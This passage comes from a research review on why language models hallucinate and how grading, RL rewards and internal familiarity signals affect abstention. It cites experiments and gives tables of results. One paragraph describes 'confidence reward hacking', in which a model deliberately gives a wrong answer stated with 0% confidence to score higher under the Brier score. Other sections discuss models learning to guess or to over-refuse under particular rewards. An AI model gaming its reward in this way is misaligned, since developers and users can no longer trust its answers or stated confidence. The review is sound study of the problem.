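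Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with two of these rewards, using reinforcement learning on MMLU and TriviaQA. On MMLU, they added a fifth option for abstaining. Both rewards gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 under the first and 0 under the second. A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3), so guessing scores better than abstaining under the first reward and worse under the second. Both trained models favoured the right answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first reward moved towards random guessing and the other moved towards abstaining.

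The result on TriviaQA was the same, though the incentive to guess there was tiny. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns −2.95 on average, compared with −3 for abstaining, so the first model may have kept guessing mainly because it already tended to guess. Kang and colleagues compared only two rewards, so their results confirm the direction of the effect but don't show that the switch comes at exactly 60%.

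### Right-or-wrong grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. The first half explains why pretraining leaves a model with false beliefs even if its training text contains no false statements. A model can learn an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, only from text that states it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

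The second half is about why later training doesn't teach models to decline such questions. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. However uncertain a model is, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, uses the example of guessing that a stranger was born on 10 September. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while declining has no chance.

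Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a model might lose points by declining there too.

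Their remedy is to choose a threshold $t$, state it in the question, and penalize wrong answers accordingly. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, the threshold formula becomes $w/(1+w)=t$, so the penalty has to be

$$w=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 75%.) Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties and explained them in the instructions. A model that adapts to a stated threshold can do well on both lenient and strict tests. If the question doesn't state the threshold, a model that often declines will do badly on a lenient test, and one that rarely declines will do badly on a strict test. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties added to the main benchmarks, because developers pay little attention to separate hallucination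 tests.

The same researchers tested the idea in a follow-up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, to four leading models. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and declines if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When each question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the average score of all four models at every penalty. (If the rule set no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

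Ordinary grading, which counts only correct answers, can make a model that guesses look better informed than one that declines. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

### Objections to the grading explanation

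A benchmark measures a model after training, so it can't teach the model anything directly. OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations don't themselves cause hallucinations. But according to the 2026 paper, developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, and this selection favours guessing. The argument is plausible, but developers can resist the pressure, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older model on this test.

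In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, makes the stronger claim that post-training destroys calibration because it penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error. This is accurate for a reward based only on correctness, but too sweeping for preference training. Raters can rank an abstention above a falsehood, and the result depends on what they prefer and what the reward model scores highly.

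Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem won't disappear as models learn more or search the web. They say some questions will remain unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, and right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

They also accept the criticism that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a model could learn to decline properly on tests that state a penalty and keep guessing everywhere else. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstained also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1911".

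It is also uncertain how well models respond to a stated penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong, and these rates barely changed as the penalty rose. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 25, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −1.6 points per question, while one that declines everything averages 0.

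The four models in the SimpleQA experiment did decline more often as the stated penalty rose. Even so, with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they too would have done better to decline every question. The type of question may explain the difference between the two experiments. A model that has never seen an obscure name may have some sign that it is guessing, while a mistake in a calculation can look just like a correct step.

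### What correctness-only training does to caution

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically uses right-or-wrong scores as the training reward, so the incentive to answer acts directly on the model. If the model sometimes gets a question right, training makes it less likely to decline that question. If it never gets the question right, answering and declining both earn 0, so the reward creates no incentive either way. Any loss of caution on such questions must come from a habit of answering that the model learned on easier ones.

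Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in this way on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has five to seven characters who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the model has to work out which is which. The researchers instructed it to reply "I don't know" if it wasn't confident. By the end of training it still got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gathers evidence that the habit of answering rather than declining spreads beyond the training task. On AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built from 20 datasets, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including in subjects the training had covered. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call unavailable software tools, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar's explanation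 is that the models had learned to always produce an output.

The 24% figure is an average over only two pairs of models, and the models in each pair may differ in more than their reward. The open model OLMo 3 is a counterexample, since it declined slightly more biographies after its training stage with verifiable rewards than before it. Correctness-only training removes any reward for declining, but how much caution a model loses seems to depend on what else the training includes and how cautious the model was at the start.

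Ravikumar considers benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. It would change which models developers select, but it would directly affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

### Why demonstrations may have to come first

A reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. Many current systems use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several replies to each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If no reply in the group is "I don't know", the reward for abstaining is never given.

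In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable amount $a$ for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. Before training, Granite declined only 0.03% of competition mathematics questions, though it was allowed to, so only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention for training to reinforce. Reinforcement learning alone improved its mathematics but never taught it to decline.

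The researchers therefore tried fine-tuning the model on "I don't know" demonstrations before the reinforcement learning. In one version, they used "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the training questions. In the other, they followed R-Tuning and used it for the questions the model had got wrong.

| Granite on competition mathematics | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with permission to decline | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
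| Reinforcement learning only ($a=-0.25$) | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random "I don't know" demonstrations first ($a=-0.5$) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| "I don't know" on missed questions first ($a=-0.5$) | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

Both kinds of demonstration solved the exploration problem, but they left the model much less accurate than reinforcement learning alone did. Jha and colleagues compare the random version with the original model and find that it halved the wrong answers while lowering accuracy by about 10 points. But reinforcement learning alone had raised accuracy to 66%. Compared with that model, the one trained on random demonstrations gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 31 fewer right ones. The one trained on targeted demonstrations gave 45 fewer right answers and nearly as many wrong ones.

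Random placement did better, which is surprising because SFT experiments have found that a model learns when to decline only if the labels fall on questions it doesn't know. The researchers attribute the result to the number of targeted demonstrations. Granite had missed so many questions that it declined about 60% of the time after training on them, and reinforcement learning never corrected this. They suggest limiting such examples to 20–30% of the data. Their test sets contained only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

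Demonstrations aren't always necessary to teach a model to decline. On multiple-choice medical questions with an "I don't know" option, Granite declined 6.6% of the time before training, and reinforcement learning alone could then change that rate. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model learned to decline with only instructions that allowed it. The main requirement is that the model sometimes declines before reinforcement learning, whatever the reason.

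### When abstaining pays too well

A large reward for abstaining can teach a model to decline every question. Jha and colleagues trained Granite and a larger model, Qwen 3 4B, on the medical questions without demonstrations, using four rewards for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
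| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

A model's average accuracy is a good guide to the abstention reward at which this collapse will happen. When Granite had to answer every question, it got 46.8% right, which gives an average of −0.06 per question under this reward scheme. If abstaining earns more than that, declining everything beats answering everything. Qwen got 67.5% right, which gives an average of 0.35, so answering everything still beat declining everything when abstaining earned 0.3. A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones can do better than either extreme, but early in training it may simply move towards the extreme with the higher reward.

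A model that collapses into declining every question can also get stuck there, even when answering some questions would bring a higher reward. Granite averaged about 0.09 per question with the behaviour it learned when abstaining earned no reward. If the reward for abstaining had been 0.3, the same behaviour would have averaged about 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 Granite got by declining everything. But a model that only declines has the exploration problem in reverse, because it no longer produces the answers that could receive a higher reward.

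Qwen's results are less impressive when compared with its behaviour before training, when it answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly if given the option to decline. After training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, it gave about 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions and almost as many wrong ones as before. With a reward of 0.3, it gave about 17 fewer of each.

### One model for each penalty

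Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$, and for competition mathematics they started from Qwen3.5-4B. The test had 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

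| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 91% | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The moderate penalty was a good trade-off. For every 100 attempts, the model gave one fewer right answer and five fewer wrong ones. With the heavy penalty, it gave about 26 fewer right answers and 9 fewer wrong ones. The researchers used scores on these same problems to choose which saved copy of each model to report, so the figures may be slightly too favorable.

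The heavy penalty rewards a model for declining even problems that the model trained without a penalty mostly gets right, so the resulting behaviour looks like severe over-refusal. If the extra abstentions simply replaced answers of the $\lambda=0$ model, about 75% of those answers would have been right, well below the 91% threshold. A high threshold makes a model withhold many right answers, so the over-refusal rate alone can't show whether the training failed or the developer set a high penalty for wrong answers.

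On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of $\lambda=1$ answered 77.5% correctly and declined 19.5%. The remaining 3% or so were wrong or malformed answers. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% right and 15% wrong. With $\lambda=10$, the model declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training but only 10% by step 300, while it kept declining nearly all the hard ones. With $\lambda=20$ and a threshold of 95%, the model ended up declining everything.

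The $\lambda=1$ model answered many of these puzzles when asked again. After the researchers retried each declined puzzle, up to 64 attempts in total, the model had 92.5% of answers right and still declined 0.5% of the puzzles. Roughly four in five of the puzzles it stopped declining became right answers and the rest became wrong ones, so retrying corrected much of the over-refusal but also raised the share of wrong answers.

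Training a separate model for every penalty is cumbersome, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on mathematics with the penalty stated in each prompt. It declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better. Kalai and colleagues' proposal needs models that adapt to the stated penalty, and this result suggests that adding the penalty to training prompts won't be enough.

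Two related methods use similar rewards. As Mohamadi and colleagues describe it, TruthRL (2025) gives a fixed three-way reward close to the $\lambda=1$ case. Abstain-R1 (2026) rewards the model for declining questions that leave out information needed for an answer, and for correctly identifying what is missing. This is a different skill from recognising a gap in its own knowledge, because the evidence is in the question.

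### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also reward the model for stating how likely it is to be right, and decide later how much confidence to require. RLCR (Damani and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse its reward along with several others. In RLCR, a right answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. At 70% confidence, these come to 0.91 and −0.49. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward works out as

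$$p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The second term penalizes misjudging the chance of being right, and it is zero when $c=p$. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is essential because the Brier score alone can favor a wrong answer. The score, a standard measure of calibration, gives $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly earns −0.25 on average if it states 50% confidence. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can arise on practical datasets, though only on some questions.

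Confidence rewards are closely related to penalties with a threshold. Imagine putting the same question to a model under every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. A stated confidence of $c$ amounts to answering whenever the threshold is below $c$ and declining otherwise. If low thresholds count for more, with a weight of $2(1-t)$, adding up the rewards gives the RLCR reward exactly:

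$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2,\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-c^2$$

Other weights also reward honesty, but they penalize mistakes differently. Suppose the true chance of being right is 70%. The table shows the expected loss from stating 90% or 50% instead, under four rewards that all equal 1 for a right answer stated with full confidence.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
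|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Extra weight on low thresholds ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Equal weight on all thresholds ("Brier-log hybrid") | 0.130 | 0.047 |

In this example, even equal weights penalize overconfidence nearly three times as heavily as underconfidence. A model that can't judge its chances exactly will tend to err in the direction that is penalized less. Tan and colleagues trained models with these and other rewards on mathematics and on questions about supplied texts, and the models generally showed the expected biases relative to one another. A developer who cares most about avoiding false confidence might choose the last reward and accept some needless doubt.

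Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with an RLCR-style model on mathematics. They counted the RLCR-style model's answer as an abstention when its stated confidence fell below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The two approaches did equally well when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when there was one, especially when it was large. However, a single model that states its confidence can serve users with different thresholds, whereas Reinforced Hesitation needs a new model for each.

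An and Xu's method scores a model's stated confidence without checking whether the answer is right. For each training question, the model writes ten answers, each followed by "sure" or "unsure", and a second model groups the answers by meaning. An answer marked "sure" earns a reward if at least five of the ten agree with it, and one marked "unsure" earns a reward if fewer do. A separate reward for right answers discourages consistent wrong answers. But the confidence reward still favors "sure" when the model repeats the same mistake every time, so it can't teach the model to express doubt about that mistake.

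An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel and tested it on TriviaQA. Their training lowered the model's right answers from 68.4% to 61.7%, while R-Tuning lowered them to 26.3%. Their model also scored higher on their measure of declining unknown questions, with 62.0 out of 100 against 51.5. On ParaRel, R-Tuning was better at declining (79.6 against 67.1), but An and Xu's model gave more right answers (59.4% against 40.5%). These scores don't directly show how many wrong answers were avoided, so the method is hard to compare with the penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues used.

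### Checked answers and human raters

In nearly all of these experiments, a program, not a human rater, checked the model's replies against reference answers. The results are therefore good evidence about reinforcement learning but weaker evidence about learning from human feedback, where a wrong answer is penalized only if someone notices the mistake.

The threshold formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose raters always recognise right answers but accept a share $m$ of wrong ones, which then earn $r$ instead of costing $w$. The threshold becomes

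$$\frac{a+(1-m)w-mr}{(1-m)(r+w)}$$

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 50% if raters catch every error. It falls to 29% if they miss 30% of errors, and to zero if they miss half. A developer could in principle compensate with a larger penalty. At a miss rate of 30%, a penalty of about 1.9 would bring the threshold back to 50%. But raters probably miss more errors on obscure subjects than on familiar ones, so a single penalty would leave the threshold too low on obscure subjects, where the model most needs to decline.

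## What a model can tell about its own knowledge

Relabelled demonstrations and penalties for wrong answers can teach a model when to decline only if it already has some internal signal of what it knows. Pretraining produces such signals, which are good at identifying subjects the model has never encountered but much weaker when it knows the subject and lacks the fact.

### Predictions by pretrained models

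Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them pretrained models without chatbot tuning. They first measured the probability that each model gave to each lettered option in multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

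The result depended on the format. If the prompt doesn't list the options, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so neither number measures its confidence in the answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" also made accuracy and calibration significantly worse. A model can therefore be well calibrated when choosing between candidate answers but poor at recognising that all of them are wrong.

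For open questions, the researchers used two other measures. To get **P(True)**, they had the model write an answer, showed it the answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to the answer being true. Answers that scored above 50% were right more often than answers in general, although models tended to assign their own answers too high a probability. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question improved the scores.

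**P(IK)**, where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. If the model gets the opening year of a bridge right in four of ten attempts, the true value is about 40%. Models need extra training to predict this number. Those trained only on trivia could also partly predict which mathematics and programming problems they would solve, though their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those problems. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that helped with the question, although the training questions had come without documents.

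P(IK) could reflect only how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge, but general difficulty probably explains part of the score.

### Calibration and ranking are different skills

Suppose a model answers 300 questions that fall into three groups of 100, and tuning changes its confidence but not its answers.

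| Right answers | Confidence before tuning | Confidence after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 95% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 85% |

Before tuning, the model is perfectly calibrated. Afterwards it overstates its chances of being right by 33 percentage points on average, but still ranks the three groups in the right order. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here the AUROC is 0.78 both before and after tuning.

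The loss of calibration still changes what the model does. With an answering threshold of 50%, the original model declines the last group and gets 150 answers right and 50 wrong. The tuned model answers everything and gets 180 right and 120 wrong. A developer who noticed the problem could restore the original behaviour by raising the threshold to 90%. Changing the threshold can't fix poor ranking, because no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

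Much of the damage that RLHF does to calibration seems to be repairable. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but that adjusting the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. With two options, a temperature of $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of 2 turns odds of 99 to 1 into about 10 to 1, which lowers a confidence of 99% to about 91%.

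The RLHF objective offers a possible reason why this works. Raters tend to prefer right answers, and answers that a pretrained model finds likely are more often right. If the reward rose exactly in step with the log-probability, so that $r(x,y)=k\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the best possible policy would be

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+k/\beta}$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and raising the temperature again would undo it. Real rewards also depend on tone and length, so in practice this can only undo the effect approximately.

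### Before and after RLHF in Llama 2

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also compared calibration before and after the later training. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) cites it among the work that found RLHF makes calibration worse. In the paper's own experiments with Llama 2, the RLHF versions were more confident and gave less varied answers than the base models. Tomani and colleagues then measured how well two signals separated right answers from wrong ones: semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, and the number of hedging words, such as "perhaps", in the reply.

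| AUROC for right against wrong answers | Semantic entropy: base → RLHF | Hedging words: base → RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| SciQA (scholarly knowledge) | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.54 |
| CoQA (questions about a supplied text) | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.43 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
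| Average | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.53 |

On average, RLHF didn't change how well semantic entropy ranked the answers, though the ranking got worse for questions about a supplied text. Semantic entropy was useless on school mathematics both before and after RLHF, and hedging words carried almost no information about errors in either version. The tuned model's answers to trivia questions therefore contained a good signal of when it was wrong, but its wording didn't convey that signal.

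Hedging words did help separate questions with no possible answer, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, from answerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 in the base model and 0.75 after RLHF. A cut-off based on these words caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions while wrongly rejecting 10% of the others. A reader can recognise such unanswerable questions from their wording alone, and RLHF seems to have taught the model to hedge on them more than on answerable questions whose answers it doesn't know.

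On the trivia questions, rejecting the 25% with the highest semantic entropy raised the RLHF model's accuracy on the rest from 84.4% to 92.6%. Out of 100 questions, the model would avoid about 10 wrong answers but also withhold about 15 right ones.

Another option is to ask the model directly. In 2023, Tian and colleagues prompted models to judge their own uncertainty and choose from a fixed list of words for confidence. Cheang and colleagues cite that study as one of several that found models' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. Tomani and colleagues add the practical objection that people don't naturally ask a chatbot for an uncertainty estimate. Rewards for stated confidence are meant to train models to match their words to the internal signal.

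### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for the source of the signal in the spread of a model's answers. They studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of them active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea.

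The researchers asked the base model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. The best features separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

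The researchers then tested whether these features affect declining in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had tuned on data that included refusals. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names. When they raised the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every time, for all four kinds of name. Raising the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could produce the "unknown" feature, it declined much less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

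The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model's activity on pretraining text, so tuning could connect refusal to an existing detector for unfamiliar names instead of having to create one. Altering the weights gives better evidence for this than steering does, because it shows that the chat model's refusals depend on the feature. Steering shows only that a strong push can produce a refusal, and the push was about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point.

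The same features also influence recall. Certain parts of the attention layers, called heads, collect facts about a name and pass them to the end of the question. These heads attended less to unknown names, and raising the "unknown" feature made them attend less to known names too. But when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names.

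Ferrando and colleagues labelled whole names as known or unknown and excluded the names in between, so their main experiment can't show what happens when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact it is asked for.

### Three names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of other features and the model's score for the next token.

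In the model studied, a group of "can't answer" features promotes replies beginning "I apologize". Features that respond to any exchange between a user and the assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears, and makes declining more likely. The model answers when "known answer" and "known entity" features become active and suppress both groups.

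| Question | "Known" features | Normal reply | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strongly active | Basketball | Suppressing the "known answer" features sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Too weak to stop the default | Declines | Raising the "known" features gave a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
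| Name one paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Names a paper that Karpathy didn't write | Strongly suppressing the "known" features eventually gave a refusal |

Features for Michael Jordan, the famous basketball player, activate the "known" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. A separate pathway supplies the word "Basketball".

The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to the model, so nothing suppresses its default "can't answer" features. Another pathway suggests a sport because the question is about sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh it. When the researchers removed the chat format and gave the model only the opening words of a sentence about Batkin's sport, it continued with "Pickleball". In the chat format, the default pathway had kept that guess out of the reply.

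The model recognised Andrej Karpathy as a deep-learning researcher, which activated several "known" features, less strongly than Jordan's name did but enough to suppress the "can't answer" group. Without having the fact, the model then gave the title "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field by other people. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the "known" features stayed inactive and the model declined. Raising those features artificially made it invent an answer for Batson too.

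The third case explains why an invented answer can sound confident. The features that control whether the model answers respond to the name, while other features determine the title. Once the default of declining is off, the model gives the most plausible title it can, and the reply doesn't show how weakly the "known" features were active. Subjects a model half-knows are therefore riskier than subjects it has never met, because a familiar name turns off the default even when the model doesn't know the answer.

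This account rests on a few prompts in one model, and the researchers report results that don't fully fit it. Raising the activity of the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects, which suggests the graphs capture only part of the mechanism.

### Recognising a subject and being right about it

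If the signal measures familiarity more than knowledge, a model should recognise names long before it can answer questions about them correctly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this on four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish chatbots. The questions asked who or what various athletes, cities, writers and musicians were, some famous, some obscure and some invented. The paper tested whether a simple classifier, or probe, could tell famous names from invented ones using the model's internal activity before it began to answer.

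| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes always described correctly: strict grading | The same: lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activity separated the names almost perfectly, but under strict grading the model couldn't describe any famous athlete correctly in all five attempts. A typical mistake was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski and then add a world championship he never won. Strict grading also failed some answers that the length limit had cut short, which is why the lenient column matters. Under lenient grading, an 11B model that declined only unfamiliar names would still describe 9 of the 42 famous athletes incorrectly.

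Simpler measures of the same activity also separated famous names from real but obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 or more, so odd spelling can't explain the result. But within the famous group, no measure reliably separated the athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The best result, an AUROC of 0.93 for the 11B model, came from only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka treats it as suggestive.

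Cheang and colleagues found a similar limit with errors that draw on a real association, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. In Llama 3 8B, a probe separated right answers from errors without such an association with an AUROC of 0.93, but only 0.69 for errors with one. The probability that the model gave to its own answer did no better than chance on the errors with an association (0.49), so the model was about as confident in them as in right answers.

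In their refusal training, a model that had learned to decline questions that led to errors without an association went on to decline 28% of those that had led to errors like "Chicago" and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. Such similar rates would be expected if the training had taught the model to refuse unfamiliar questions.

Models carry some information about whether their answers are wrong, beyond whether the subject is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of a small Gemma model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, on questions the model answered rather than declined. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation.

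Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate uncertainty from error. They sorted multiple-choice questions by whether the model was right and whether it was confident. They compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers to identify features linked only to uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident right answers to identify features linked only to error. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 700 features linked only to uncertainty, 255 linked only to error and 102 linked to both.

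Suppressing most of the error features one at a time barely changed the model's accuracy, so they may register a mistake without influencing the answer. Many of them also changed category when the researchers moved the boundary between confident and uncertain. Suppressing 55 of the features linked to both error and uncertainty made the model's probabilities far more concentrated, cutting their entropy by 75%, but raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Tuning that made a model more confident in a similar way would barely improve its accuracy.

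Three of the features linked to both were enough to predict whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.79. If the model answered only the 53% of questions that looked safest by this measure, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. For every 100 questions, it would avoid about 28 wrong answers but also withhold about 19 right ones. This signal is useful, but the model had four options to choose from in the experiment, and it would not have that help with an open question about an obscure fact.

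### A signal that the chatbot may not use

The Bielik models almost never declined, even when their internal activity clearly marked a name as unfamiliar. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of which were about people who don't exist.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the work to twelve chatbots and examined the answers of four in detail. The new questions covered 1,200 real Polish people and places, from famous to obscure, and 240 invented ones.

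| Model | AUROC, real against invented names | Correlation of familiarity score with popularity | Answers declined, of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 779 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0 |

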